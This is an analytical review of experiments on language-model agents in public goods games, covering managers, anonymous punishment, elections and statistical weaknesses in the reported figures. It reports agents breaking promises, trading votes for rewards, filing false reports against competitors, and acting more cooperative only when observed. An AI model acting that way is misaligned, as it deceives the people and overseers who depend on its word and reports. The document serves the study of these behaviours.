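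The manager is permanent in some versions, and in others the role rotates every round or goes to the winner of an election held every five rounds. Before an election, the manager defends its record, and the candidates make speeches and can privately offer deals to voters. The candidate with the most votes wins, and the current manager may run again and vote for itself.

Seyedin and colleagues write that they ran each version five times, but their appendix gives a range of two to five. A 20-round game contains 100 decisions, so percentages from five games should be multiples of 0.2. Several results on communication, such as 55.5% and 4.5%, are not multiples of 0.2 but would be possible with two games. The researchers report no margins of error and advise caution about differences of a few percentage points.

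### Talk without a manager

The figures of 16% and 0% come from groups that had neither a manager nor any way to communicate. A separate experiment varied communication and left out the manager. It included a version without messages, which should have repeated the original baseline. These are the cooperation rates:

| Model | No messages, baseline | No messages, repeat | Public and private messages |
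|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 55.5% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 97% | 100% |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 4.5% | 95% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0% | 62% |

With messages but no manager, Grok cooperated in 95% of decisions and Qwen in 62%. Adding a manager therefore raised Grok's cooperation by about 5 percentage points, not 84. For Qwen, the change ranged from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 14, depending on how the manager got the job.

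Even these smaller differences are uncertain, because the same game gave very different results in the two batches without messages. Gemini's result fell by about 40 points from one batch to the other, and DeepSeek's rose by 33. Qwen's cooperation rate with an elected manager also varied between experiments. It was at most 76% in the experiment on types of manager, but 88.5% or 96.5% in another, depending on what a sentence in the prompt told agents about the other players. The two experiments apparently differed only in that sentence.

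Seyedin and colleagues interpret the 8-point gap between those last two figures as a small effect of belief. Qwen cooperated less when it didn't know whether the others were human, and more when it believed they all were. The other five models cooperated in 96–100% of decisions whatever they believed, and telling agents which models they were playing with changed nothing. But Qwen's results differed between the two experiments by more than the 8 points attributed to belief.

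Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against treating the presence of a message as a single change, because the effect could come from what the message proposes, from having any extra text in the prompt, from knowing who wrote it, or from comparing it with what the sender did. The type of message seemed to matter in the Hierarchical Game. Grok cooperated in 95% of decisions with public messages alone but in 77.5% with private messages alone, perhaps because only a public message can give the whole group the same plan.

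None of the twelve experiments includes groups with a manager but no messages, so they can't fully separate the effects of talk and management.

Most models cooperate in nearly every decision once they can talk, so the cooperation rate can't rise much further. Mean contributions are more informative. For single-model groups with a manager, Seyedin and colleagues tabulate them only for elected managers who pay to hold the role. The figures below are for a cost of 3 tokens per round, and a cost of 5 gave similar results:

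| Model | Messages, no manager | Messages and elected manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Grok 3 | 19.0 | 18.9 |

On average, contributions were only half a token higher with a manager. GPT-4o gave almost 5 tokens more and Claude gave 3.5 fewer, although both models' cooperation rates were close to 100% with or without a manager. Some Claude groups may have settled on 16 tokens as a fair amount, since two of Claude's quoted private messages mention giving 16.

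Having a manager didn't clearly make Qwen more honest. Without one, Qwen broke its word in 20.3% of messages containing a promise when it could send both kinds of message, and in 33.5% when it could send only public ones. With a manager, the rate was between 13% and 33%. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that governance changes what agents do but not whether they lie about it. These figures fit the claim about lying, but the claim about what agents do depends largely on the comparison with groups that couldn't talk.

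### Mixed groups with and without a manager

Seyedin and colleagues made a fairer comparison with groups of five different models, each group leaving out one of the six. All of these groups could talk, and they played both with an elected manager and without one:

| Model left out | Cooperation with manager | Cooperation without manager | Mean contribution without manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 99.5% | 18.2 |
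| Gemini | 99% | 90% | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek | 99% | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| Grok | 99% | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 84% | 16.8 |
| Claude | 100% | 80.5% | 12.9 |

Cooperation averaged about 99% with a manager and 88% without one. This is the study's best evidence that a manager helps, but it doesn't show that punishment was the reason, because adding a manager also introduced oversight, rewards and elections.

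Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 points in the groups that included Qwen and barely affected the group without it. Seyedin and colleagues argue that a group without a manager can restrain one free-rider but not two. They point out that when Qwen and Grok played together without a manager, both drifted towards contributing nothing by round 20. In a further test, four Claude agents kept one Qwen agent contributing almost everything, and the group's cooperation rate was 99.5%.

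However, the group that left out Grok also had only one habitual free-rider, and its cooperation rate still fell to 85.5%. Agents contributed zero in 29 of 200 decisions, and Qwen, which made 40 of the decisions, could have been responsible for all 29. So the important difference may be that Qwen was playing with four Claude agents, not that it was the only free-rider. Each group played two games, so the difference could also be due to chance.

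The cooperation rate is also a misleading way to rank these groups. Among the unmanaged groups that included Qwen, the one without Gemini had the highest cooperation rate but the lowest mean contribution. The group without Grok cooperated less often but gave 4.6 tokens more on average. Under the payoff formula, the group without Grok gained about 51 tokens per round from the pot, compared with 37.5 for the group without Gemini.

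### The threat of punishment and its use

The threat of a fine may have been enough by itself when Seyedin and colleagues put a permanent manager from one model in charge of four workers from another. They list zero punishments and zero rewards for every pairing:

| Manager | Workers | Cooperation | Mean contribution | Group's gain over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Grok | 100% | 20.0 | 1,520 |
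| Grok | Claude | 100% | 19.9 | 1,480 |
| Grok | Qwen | 95% | 19.0 | 1,439 |
| Claude | Qwen | 92.5% | 18.4 | 1,430 |
| Qwen | Claude | 100% | 10.0 | 1,261 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen | 91.2% | 13.4 | 1,254 |

The manager had the same powers in every pairing, so threats alone can't explain these results. Qwen workers gave 19 tokens under Grok and 13.4 under GPT-4o. Claude workers gave 10 tokens under Qwen, half of what Claude groups gave when they could talk and had no manager. The managers' messages or contributions may have set an example that the workers followed.

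If the zeros are correct, the managers also failed to carry out the threat when they had reason to. Qwen workers gave nothing in 5% to 9% of decisions, and no manager fined them for it. Private threats were rare too. Across all twelve experiments, only Claude warned of punishment in private messages. It did so 13 times, always while campaigning to become manager.

But the zeros may be wrong. Under the payoff formula, five agents who contribute everything for 20 rounds end up 1,200 tokens better off as a group than if they had all kept their tokens, and every gain in the table is larger than that. Rewards could have added to the total, and a DeepSeek agent in one of the experiments wrote that the manager's adjustments had been favourable after high contributions.

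Even rewards don't fully explain the totals. In the experiment on types of manager, groups managed by Claude gained up to 340 tokens per agent. Full cooperation is worth 240 per agent, and spending the whole reward budget every round would add only 80, for a total of 320. The figures would fit if the program paid out rewards without charging the manager for them, or the gains may have been measured differently. Someone would need to check the game logs before treating the zeros as evidence that the threat was enough.

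This problem also affects the claims about which models manage well. Seyedin and colleagues rank managers by these gains, with Claude first and Grok second. They describe Grok as a silent manager that enforces through punishment alone, but their table lists no punishments by Grok.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes a way to test whether agents would carry out a threat of punishment. It studies language-model agents that trade or set prices. Their profits can be high because they would punish a rival for competing, or because they have habits that only look like an enforced agreement. The test copies a game in progress, forces one agent to deviate in the copy, and keeps the random seeds the same so that the two versions can be compared. An experimenter could apply the same test to the Hierarchical Game by forcing one worker to contribute nothing and checking whether the manager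 fines it.

A second useful test would use a manager who can watch and talk but can't punish or reward. Seyedin and colleagues list the manager's powers among the features they vary and print a prompt for a manager who can only punish, but none of their twelve experiments compares managers with different powers.

The closest evidence is in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026). Agents harvest a shared resource that regrows, and the game ends early if they take too much. A leader proposes a policy and sees how much each agent harvested, but can't fine anyone. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted 128.6% longer.

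Some of this gain probably came from the makeup of the groups. The leaderless groups had only neutral agents, while each group with elections had four agents with assigned personalities, usually including at least one altruist. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents, the altruists harvested about 3 to 5 units per cycle, less than the 6 or so that each agent could sustainably take, so the resource could have lasted longer even if nobody followed the leader. With a competitive GPT-4o agent as permanent leader, the resource ran out sooner than it did without a leader, lasting 1.1 cycles instead of 1.9, and the leader alone took about 35 units per cycle.

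Mentioning a fine can make agents less likely to follow a rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, told twelve models acting as a purchasing assistant that the law required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. With no mention of a fine, ten models complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven of the twelve, including from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash. The other five still complied every time.

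An agent that only compares costs should break this rule, because doing so saves $2,400 for certain and carries only a small chance of losing the same amount. But such an agent should have broken the rule even more readily when there was no fine. The small fine seems to have led some models to treat it as the price of breaking the law, much as small private fines may have weakened people's wish to cooperate in Xiao and Houser's experiment. Fines may weaken cooperation less in the Hierarchical Game, because the prompt already tells agents to maximise their earnings.

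An older experiment also produced order without any recorded punishment. In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), nine agents running on GPT-3.5 could farm, trade or rob each other. An agent that gave in to a robber became its permanent subordinate in return for protection, and eventually one agent ruled all the others. Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39.1% of actions before this point to 3.7% afterwards.

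Dai and colleagues compare this to Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape violence by submitting to a sovereign. But the rules produced part of the result. The prompt limited whom agents could rob once they had a superior, and subordinates couldn't refuse when their superior robbed them. According to the prompt, a superior would punish anyone who cheated in a trade, but the game had no action for punishing, so it can't show whether a ruler's fines would keep the peace.

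### When the manager is the problem

Seyedin and colleagues also tested whether agents would misuse the manager's role. In one experiment, the elected manager received a salary of 5 tokens per round, and they counted how often agents privately offered deals. Rates are per 100 agent-rounds, where one agent playing one round counts as one:

| Model | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
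| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The salary is worth 25 tokens over a five-round term, so agents told to maximise their earnings have a good reason to campaign for the job. Seyedin and colleagues describe the deals as offers to exchange votes for rewards, and the increase as a sign of corruption, but only one of their four printed examples mentions a vote. In that example, Claude promises to reward cooperators if elected and asks for support. In the others, Qwen, Gemini and GPT-4o propose that both agents contribute more, which would help the group. No one has checked the categories against human judgment, so the number of vote trades is unknown.

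Agents often broke the deals they made. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward, agents fulfilled only 18%. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. An agent that trades its vote for a reward therefore has little assurance of receiving it, although vote-trading could still distort an election if voters believe the promises.

Elections rarely removed a manager. Single-model groups kept theirs in all 27 recorded elections, and mixed groups changed theirs in 4 of 48, each time passing the role between Claude and Grok. The total of 27 is puzzling, because five games for each of the six models should have produced at least 90 elections in single-model groups.

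Seyedin and colleagues explain that challengers split the opposition vote, so the manager could win without majority support. Vote splitting can't be the whole explanation, because if all five agents voted for themselves, a random tie-break would let the manager keep the job only a fifth of the time. At least some agents must have preferred the current manager.

The agents may have had little reason to choose anyone else, because every candidate in a single-model group is a copy of the same model and most groups were already contributing in nearly every round. Installing a manager who fines the highest contributors would be a better test of whether agents can vote out a bad leader. Elections also did not clearly increase cooperation. Cooperation was highest under permanent managers, followed by elected and then rotating ones, whereas the Ugandan farmers contributed more when they had elected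 their monitor.

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) had agents play government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three systems of authority. A separate model then judged the transcripts for corruption. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, severe corruption appeared in none of the runs under one system and in 40% under another. With GPT-5-mini, the rate ranged from 10% to 50%.

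Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that, for models that aren't corrupt in almost every run, the structure of government matters more than the choice of model. But judging from the percentages, most combinations of model and system had only about ten runs, and the systems differ in several ways at once. The systems also affected the models differently, with GPT-5-mini most often severely corrupt under the one labelled communist and Claude under the one labelled federal.

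Even a central punisher that isn't corrupt can cause harm if it acts on false information. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied a platform that relies on agents to report each other and immediately removes any agent that is reported. Half of the agents were trained on bad advice and insecure code, which made them more likely to break the platform's rules. In two of the three settings, these agents also filed false reports against competitors, and the platform removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as badly behaved ones.

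In the third setting, agents shared a fishery, and the badly behaved agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt point out that reporting an agent that overfishes protects the reporter's own future catch, while an agent competing for customers benefits from the removal of any competitor. Reporting can therefore help or harm a group, depending on what its members gain from it.

Agents that write their own rules seem to prefer central enforcement. In 30 runs in *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt and never proposed that agents pay to punish each other. All the penalties they proposed were for an overseer or the game's software to apply. *Institutional AI* (2026) limits the enforcer's discretion by publishing the rules and sanctions in advance and keeping a permanent log of enforcement. This should make punishment easier to predict, but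 it doesn't prevent false reports.

Ye and Steinhardt reduced that problem by keeping a reliability score for each agent and penalising repeated false reports more heavily. Their best version removed half as many well-behaved agents as the original platform while catching the same share of badly behaved ones.

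## The experiment on anonymous punishment and broken promises

The claim that honest models cheat under anonymous punishment comes from one of the twelve experiments by Seyedin and colleagues. Groups of five copies of one model played the Hierarchical Game with an elected manager and could send public and private messages. The experimenters varied what agents could learn about the manager's punishments and rewards. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok kept all their promises when punishment was public but broke between 2% and 4.3% of them when it was anonymous.

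### What the agents read

Everyone sees a transparent punishment and the manager's reason for it, while only the target learns of a hidden one. Under anonymous punishment, agents read in the prompt that they will see a loss of tokens but "will NOT know who punished you or why".

The anonymous prompt reveals much of what it is meant to hide. It opens with "After the manager acts", which makes the source of a fine easy to guess. Seyedin and colleagues' claim that the target still can't be certain the loss was deliberate is doubtful, because the prompt explains that a punishment will appear as a loss and describes no other way for an agent to lose tokens after the payout. The anonymous condition therefore hides the reason for a fine from the worker more than it hides the source.

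The hidden and anonymous conditions also conceal rewards from the rest of the group, while the transparent condition makes them public. In groups whose agents contribute in nearly every round, a manager has more occasion to reward than to punish, so concealment may mainly have kept the other members from learning who had earned a reward.

### How the experiment detects a broken promise

A contribution breaks a promise if it differs from the announced amount by more than 5 tokens or 25%, which in practice means 25%. Private messages don't count. A program searches the public ones for promised numbers by pattern matching, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classifies those that contain none.

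As Seyedin and colleagues describe it, the rule ignores the direction of the gap. An agent that promises 10 tokens and gives 16 has broken its promise by this measure, although the group is better off. For messages without a number, the rule accepts these whole-number contributions:

| How the classifier reads the message | Assumed promise | Contributions that keep it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 17.5 | 14 to 20 |
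| Medium | 11 | 9 to 13 |
| Low | 3.5 | 3 or 4 |

Some Claude agents gave about 16 tokens, which keeps the promise if the classifier labels the message "high" but breaks it if the classifier labels the same message "medium".

The measured rate can therefore rise because agents give less, announce more, or word their messages differently. Seyedin and colleagues don't break down contributions or announcements by visibility, so we can't tell from their figures which of these happened. They warn that the classifier adds noise when it labels vaguer promises and might be biased towards GPT-4o, which comes from the same model family.

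### The rates under each condition

These are the percentages of messages flagged as broken promises. The paper's text gives no hidden rate for GPT-4o or Qwen:

| Model | Transparent | Hidden | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | – | 2.4 |
| Grok 3 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2 | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4 | – | 21.7 |

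Seyedin and colleagues conclude that transparency keeps most models honest but makes no difference to Qwen. The results for Claude, GPT-4o and Grok fit the claim that transparency keeps models honest. DeepSeek kept every promise, and Qwen broke about a fifth of its promises whether punishment was transparent or anonymous.

If anonymity in particular leads to more broken promises, anonymous punishment should produce more of them than hidden punishment. Both conditions hide the punishment from the rest of the group, but only the anonymous one also hides its source and reason from the target. Averaged over the four models with figures for all three conditions, the rate of broken promises was 1.1% under transparent punishment, 3.6% under hidden punishment and 3.4% under anonymous punishment. On that average, hiding punishment from the group accounts for the whole rise, with no further increase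 when the source and reason are also hidden from the target.

This result depends heavily on Gemini, which broke more promises under hidden than under anonymous punishment. Without Gemini, the averages are 0%, 1.1% and 2.1%, with about half of the rise between the second and third.

Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's result is in the wrong direction. Its two rates differ by 4 points, about as much as Grok's rate rose from transparent to anonymous punishment. If Gemini's difference is noise, Grok's rise could be too, although chance produces larger swings in a rate near 10% than in one near zero.

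### How much a rate of 2% can show

Five games of 20 rounds give 500 agent-rounds, so a rate of 2% would mean ten messages. The true number may be smaller, because the rate is a share of only the messages that contain a promise, and Seyedin and colleagues don't report how many there were. Four of the published rates (4.3%, 7.3%, 11.3% and 21.7%) can't be shares of 500. Claude's 0.6% could be three messages out of 500 or one out of 170, and GPT-4o's 2.4% could be twelve out of 500 or one out of 42.

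Promises that include a number may be especially rare. The paper reports only 143 from Qwen, apparently across all twelve experiments, and Qwen broke 19 of them.

Some versions of the game may have run only twice, as noted earlier, so 200 messages is as plausible a starting point as 500. If every message were independent of the others, the true rates would probably lie in these ranges:

| Broken promises | Observed rate | 95% interval |
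|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 0% | 0 to 0.7% |
| 10 of 500 | 2% | 1.0 to 3.6% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0 to 1.8% |
| 4 of 200 | 2% | 0.5 to 5.0% |

With 500 messages in each condition, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 500 tries, compared with about once in eight tries with 200 messages.

But the messages aren't independent, because the five agents are copies of one model, they read each other's messages, and every prompt contains the history of the game. A single agent that wrote the same enthusiastic message and gave 12 tokens in each of ten rounds would produce all ten broken promises.

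Even a weak correlation of 0.05 between messages from the same game would mean that 500 messages from five games carry only about as much information as 84 independent ones. If none of 84 independent messages broke a promise, the true rate of broken promises could still be as high as 4.3%, Grok's rate under anonymous punishment.

Knowing how the broken promises were spread across games would help to settle this, but Seyedin and colleagues give only the overall rates. If all ten came from one game, the result may reflect only that one unusual game. If every anonymous game had two and no transparent game had any, a split that clean would occur by chance only about once in 126 tries.

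The transparent figures also come from a different batch of games, the experiment on types of manager. When the same researchers repeated their game without messages, Gemini's cooperation rate fell by about 40 points from one batch to the next, so a difference of 2 to 4 points between batches may have nothing to do with visibility. The hidden and anonymous games are easier to compare because they belong to the same experiment, but there the rates rose by only 1.4 points for Claude and 1.7 for Grok.

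There is also some doubt about which models played. The appendix lists eight versions of the game, a hidden and an anonymous one for each of Claude, GPT-4o, Grok and Qwen. The results also include DeepSeek, which stayed perfectly honest, and Gemini, which moved in the wrong direction, with no explanation of where their hidden and anonymous figures came from.

The rates don't separate workers from managers either. A manager also announces and makes contributions, and it would send about 100 of the 500 messages, so all ten broken promises could have been the manager's. In that case the result would be about managers who face less public scrutiny, not about workers who don't know who fined them.

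There are so few broken promises that a person could read them all. Each reply includes a field for the agent's thinking, which might show whether the agent meant to mislead the others, changed its mind or misread the game.

### What could explain a real increase

Seyedin and colleagues compare their result to the human experiment in which pictures of eyes made people pay more for coffee, and conclude that honesty depends on being watched. The manager watches the workers in every condition, so if agents really do break more promises when punishment is anonymous, the audience that matters would have to be the other agents. They might learn from a public justification which agent broke a promise.

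Another possible explanation is that the agents learned less, because a fine without a reason doesn't tell a worker what to change. This explanation requires that managers imposed fines, but Seyedin and colleagues don't report how many there were in this experiment. They list none in their games with a permanent manager from another model. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok also contributed in nearly every round under an elected manager, which left little obvious free-riding to punish. If managers imposed no fines in this experiment, the agents can't have learned from them and were reacting only to the description of the punishment.

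Visible rewards and justifications may also help a group agree on how much to give. If everyone reads that the manager rewarded the agents who gave 20, the next announcements and contributions are both likely to be 20. Without that information, agents may announce one amount and then adjust their contributions to what others say or to last round's total. Some would then give less than they announced and others more, and the published rates would count both as deception.

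Finally, the wording of the prompt could change how agents write. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. They told the agents that they were being monitored by people, monitored by an automated system, watched by a passive audience that wasn't evaluating them, or not watched at all. During a debate, the agents' vocabulary grew 24–25% more varied under human monitoring, 22% under automated monitoring and 18% with a passive audience. Messages were longer with a passive audience.

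The experiment measured style rather than honesty, but GPT-4o-mini has to interpret style when a promise contains no number. A sentence about who can see a punishment might make agents sound more or less committed, which would change the measured rate of broken promises even if every contribution stayed the same.

Telling a model that it is being watched doesn't always make it disclose more. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), researchers gave models questions with hints and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned the hints. It did in 21.8% of trials when the models were told their reasoning was being observed, and in 20.7% otherwise, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

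### Broken promises when everyone can see them

Agents can break nearly all their promises in a game where the others will find out. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model play a public goods game for ten rounds. Each agent started each round with 5 tokens and got back 0.3 tokens for each one it contributed, almost the same return as in the Hierarchical Game. Agents wrote a private plan, took turns announcing a contribution, and then chose what to give. After each round, everyone saw all the announcements and contributions and rated how much they trusted each of the others, but nobody could punish.

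Each model played 20 games. The contributions below follow from the agents' average earnings:

| Model | Broken promises, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 | Mean contribution, round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 62% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 8% | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 87% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Claude agents broke their promises less often after the first round, which gives some support to the idea that exposure makes agents honest. The printed prompts call the final choice private and don't mention that the others will see it later, so agents may have learned this only when the first round ended. But Llama agents also learned this and kept breaking their promises. All the games revealed contributions, so there is no version without exposure for comparison.

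Agents could also be honest without cooperating. GPT-5.2 agents kept 95% of their promises in the last round while contributing almost nothing, so most of them must have announced that they would give nothing. Such a group would look excellent if judged only by its broken promises, which is why the missing contributions matter so much in the visibility experiment.

In all three models, more than 90% of the broken promises in this game matched the plan the agent had already written in private. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect what produced the decision. The prompt also asks for the intended action and the public announcement as separate items, which may suggest to a model that they can differ.

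A second experiment also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which broke at most 2% of its promises in the Hierarchical Game. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned the promises. They told a model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. In a single-round, five-player public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 48% of these promises. DeepSeek-v3.2 broke 21%, although an earlier version of that model never broke a promise in the Hierarchical Game.

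The two games differ in many ways. In the one-round game, the promises weren't the model's own, no later round could bring consequences, and a difference of a single token counted as a broken promise. The comparison still supports Seyedin and colleagues' broader conclusion that a model's honesty depends on the rules of the game. It also suggests that the choice of game can matter far more than the visibility of punishment, which changed Claude's rate by 2 points.

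Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases of a broken promise. For most models, the reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, whereas "cheating" usually implies that the cheat knows about the promise. Reminding agents of a promise they ignore may help more than having others observe them.

### Contributions in public and in private

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* tests the effect of observation more directly, though on contributions rather than promises. Ten agents started with 10 tokens each and played ten rounds, carrying their wealth over from one round to the next. Agents in public groups saw what each of the others had contributed, while those in anonymous groups saw only the average. Some groups included one or two scripted agents that always contributed everything.

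Without scripted agents, contributions in anonymous groups fell by about 3 percentage points of the agents' wealth per round. Showing individual contributions almost exactly cancelled this decline. If both kinds of group started at the same level, public groups would be contributing about 28 points more by the tenth round. The estimate seems to be for DeepSeek-V3, the reference model in the statistical analysis, and the effect on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash may differ. The researchers ran each version three times at a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the three runs may be nearly identical.

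It's unclear whether agents gave more because others could see them. Agents in the public groups also had more information, so they could see when one player gave everything and copy that player. Showing individual contributions without names would preserve that information while protecting each agent's reputation.

Unlike the other models, GPT-4.1 gave more than it expected the others to give when contributions were public and two of the ten players were scripted. The paper calls this a "chameleon effect" and argues that the model feigned altruism under scrutiny and went back to self-interest as soon as it ended.

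The paper's follow-up test doesn't fit very well with the idea that GPT-4.1 was only performing for an audience. After the first game, each agent played one round with nine strangers, with no history of contributions. GPT-4.1 mostly invested very little, but it stayed more cooperative if it had come from the public groups with two scripted players. A model that was only performing should have stopped cooperating there too. However, the agents kept a summary of their beliefs from the first game, so GPT-4.1 may have been more cooperative simply because it had recorded that people tend to cooperate.

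### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test of anonymous punishment would ask each agent to state its promised number in a separate field, so that no classifier is needed to infer the promise. A scripted manager would fine every shortfall by the same rule in every game, and the experimenter would record whether agents gave more or less than they promised.

The experimenter would then vary three things separately: whether the target learns who imposed the fine, whether it learns why, and whether the rest of the group sees the fine. That makes eight versions of the game. To make the source uncertain, at least two agents would need the power to punish, or the program would sometimes have to remove tokens at random. In a ninth version, the prompt could describe anonymous punishment, but the manager would never use it.

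The timing and pattern of broken promises would then point to different explanations:

| What the experimenter finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More broken promises in round 1, before any fine | The wording of the prompt |
| A difference only after a worker's own fine, when it gets no reason | Weaker learning |
| A difference whenever the group can't see fines | Loss of public exposure or of shared information |
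| A difference when only the punisher's identity is missing | Anonymity itself |
| Gaps that go equally in both directions | Poor coordination |

The third result would still leave two possibilities. To tell them apart, the experimenter could publish the manager's reasons without naming the fined agents. This would keep the information but remove the exposure.

Such an experiment would need more games than Seyedin and colleagues ran. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 2.5% would require about 575 promises on each side of a comparison if the promises were independent. With the correlation of 0.05 assumed above, it would require about 3,400 promises on each side, or 35 games of 100 messages. Every game in the eight main versions counts towards all three comparisons, so nine games per version would be enough, or 72 for each model.

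## Simulated commons, markets and research teams

Researchers have simulated agents that share a fishery, run competing firms or work on the same research problems. These agents have more ways to cheat than players in a public goods game, and more ways to catch each other cheating. When the agents run competing firms, cooperation between them harms their customers, who pay higher prices.

### Strategies written into the prompt

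In a diner's dilemma, a group agrees to split a restaurant bill equally, so each member is tempted to order the expensive meal and let the others pay for most of it. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, used this game to test a 1992 mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in which punishment can sustain cooperation in fairly large groups. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate in two groups of four, and each followed one of four strategies from the model:

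- **Easy-going cooperators** order the cheap meal and never punish.
- **Cooperator-punishers** order the cheap meal and punish anyone who orders the expensive one.
- **Moralists** do the same, and also punish agents who fail to punish.
- **Reluctant cooperators** order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, and the cheap one from then on.

Everyone could see the orders, and an agent's strategy determined whether it punished. After each meal, a formula compared each agent's earnings with those of another agent picked at random, and set the chance that it would switch to the other's strategy. There were two starting mixes, and each played ten meals under three sets of punishment costs:

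| Reluctant cooperators at the start | Costs left unstated | Punisher pays 1, target loses 3 | Punisher pays 1, target loses 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators took over | Punishers and moralists remained | Moralists took over |
| 3 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators took over | Moralists took over | Punishers and moralists remained |

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues conclude that language-model agents can reproduce the evolution of cooperation that the mathematical model predicts. But the design builds in much of this result. Each agent's prompt specified how to behave, the agents always chose meals as instructed, and the formula determined which strategies spread. With the setting used, an agent has about a 95% chance of switching to a strategy that earned 3 units more. Once the stated fine is large enough to leave defectors poorer than cooperators, the formula makes defection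 less common, whether or not the language model tends to act fairly.

The model had more influence when the costs were unstated, because it had to decide how severe the punishment was. It apparently chose penalties too small to deter anyone, though this result comes from only two runs.

If reluctant cooperators spread, that might not mean agents order the expensive meal more often either, since reluctant cooperators cooperate once someone has punished them. The published charts show how many agents held each strategy, but a count of the meals would have been more useful. The contest between punishers and moralists is even less informative. When nobody orders the expensive meal, the two strategies lead to the same behaviour and earnings, so which one prevails is a matter of chance.

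### A fishery with no stated payoffs

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave their agents much less guidance. Ten villagers fish from a lake whose stock regrows between rounds. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, has to eat a fixed amount of fish every round, and dies if its payoff becomes negative. The prompt contains no formula linking effort to payoff, so agents have to infer the link from their own outcomes and those of others.

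Each agent in the village sees what some of the others did and earned, and may pick one to punish at a price stated in the prompt. The agents also propose fishing policies in words, vote for one, and judge for themselves whether someone has violated it.

Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only for simple programs that followed fixed rules. Cooperation among these programs collapsed quickly when punishment ended after round 15. The language-model agents could punish throughout, but some groups lost the vote, the information about other villagers' results, or both. Groups with only the vote survived for an average of 27.1 rounds, groups with only the information for 17.6, and groups with neither for 16.2. The overall average implies about 23 rounds for groups with both. A shared policy therefore seems to help, but the comparison can't show whether punishment helped the language-model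 agents.

Survival is also an imperfect measure of cooperation. A run ended when the fish ran out or when the first villager starved, so a group could fail by fishing too little. Some groups that started with altruistic instructions failed this way while the lake still had plenty of fish.

In the rule-based runs, "altruistic" programs punished violators at most 10% of the time and "selfish" ones 40–50% of the time, so comparing them does not separate the effect of greed from that of punishment. The general settings also put the cost of punishing at zero. If the language-model agents played under that setting, they saved nothing by leaving punishment to others.

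The policies that agents wrote differed by model. In one example from the well-stocked lake, DeepSeek-R1 agents had agreed by round 50 on a narrow range of effort "with penalties", while GPT-4o agents only encouraged each other to keep their effort down. DeepSeek-R1 groups often lasted to the 50-round limit in this lake, compared with about 30 rounds for GPT-4o. But the DeepSeek-R1 groups also lowered their effort sooner, then raised it slightly later on, so the penalties may have contributed little to their longer survival.

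### Voluntary sanctions and a regulator in a marketplace

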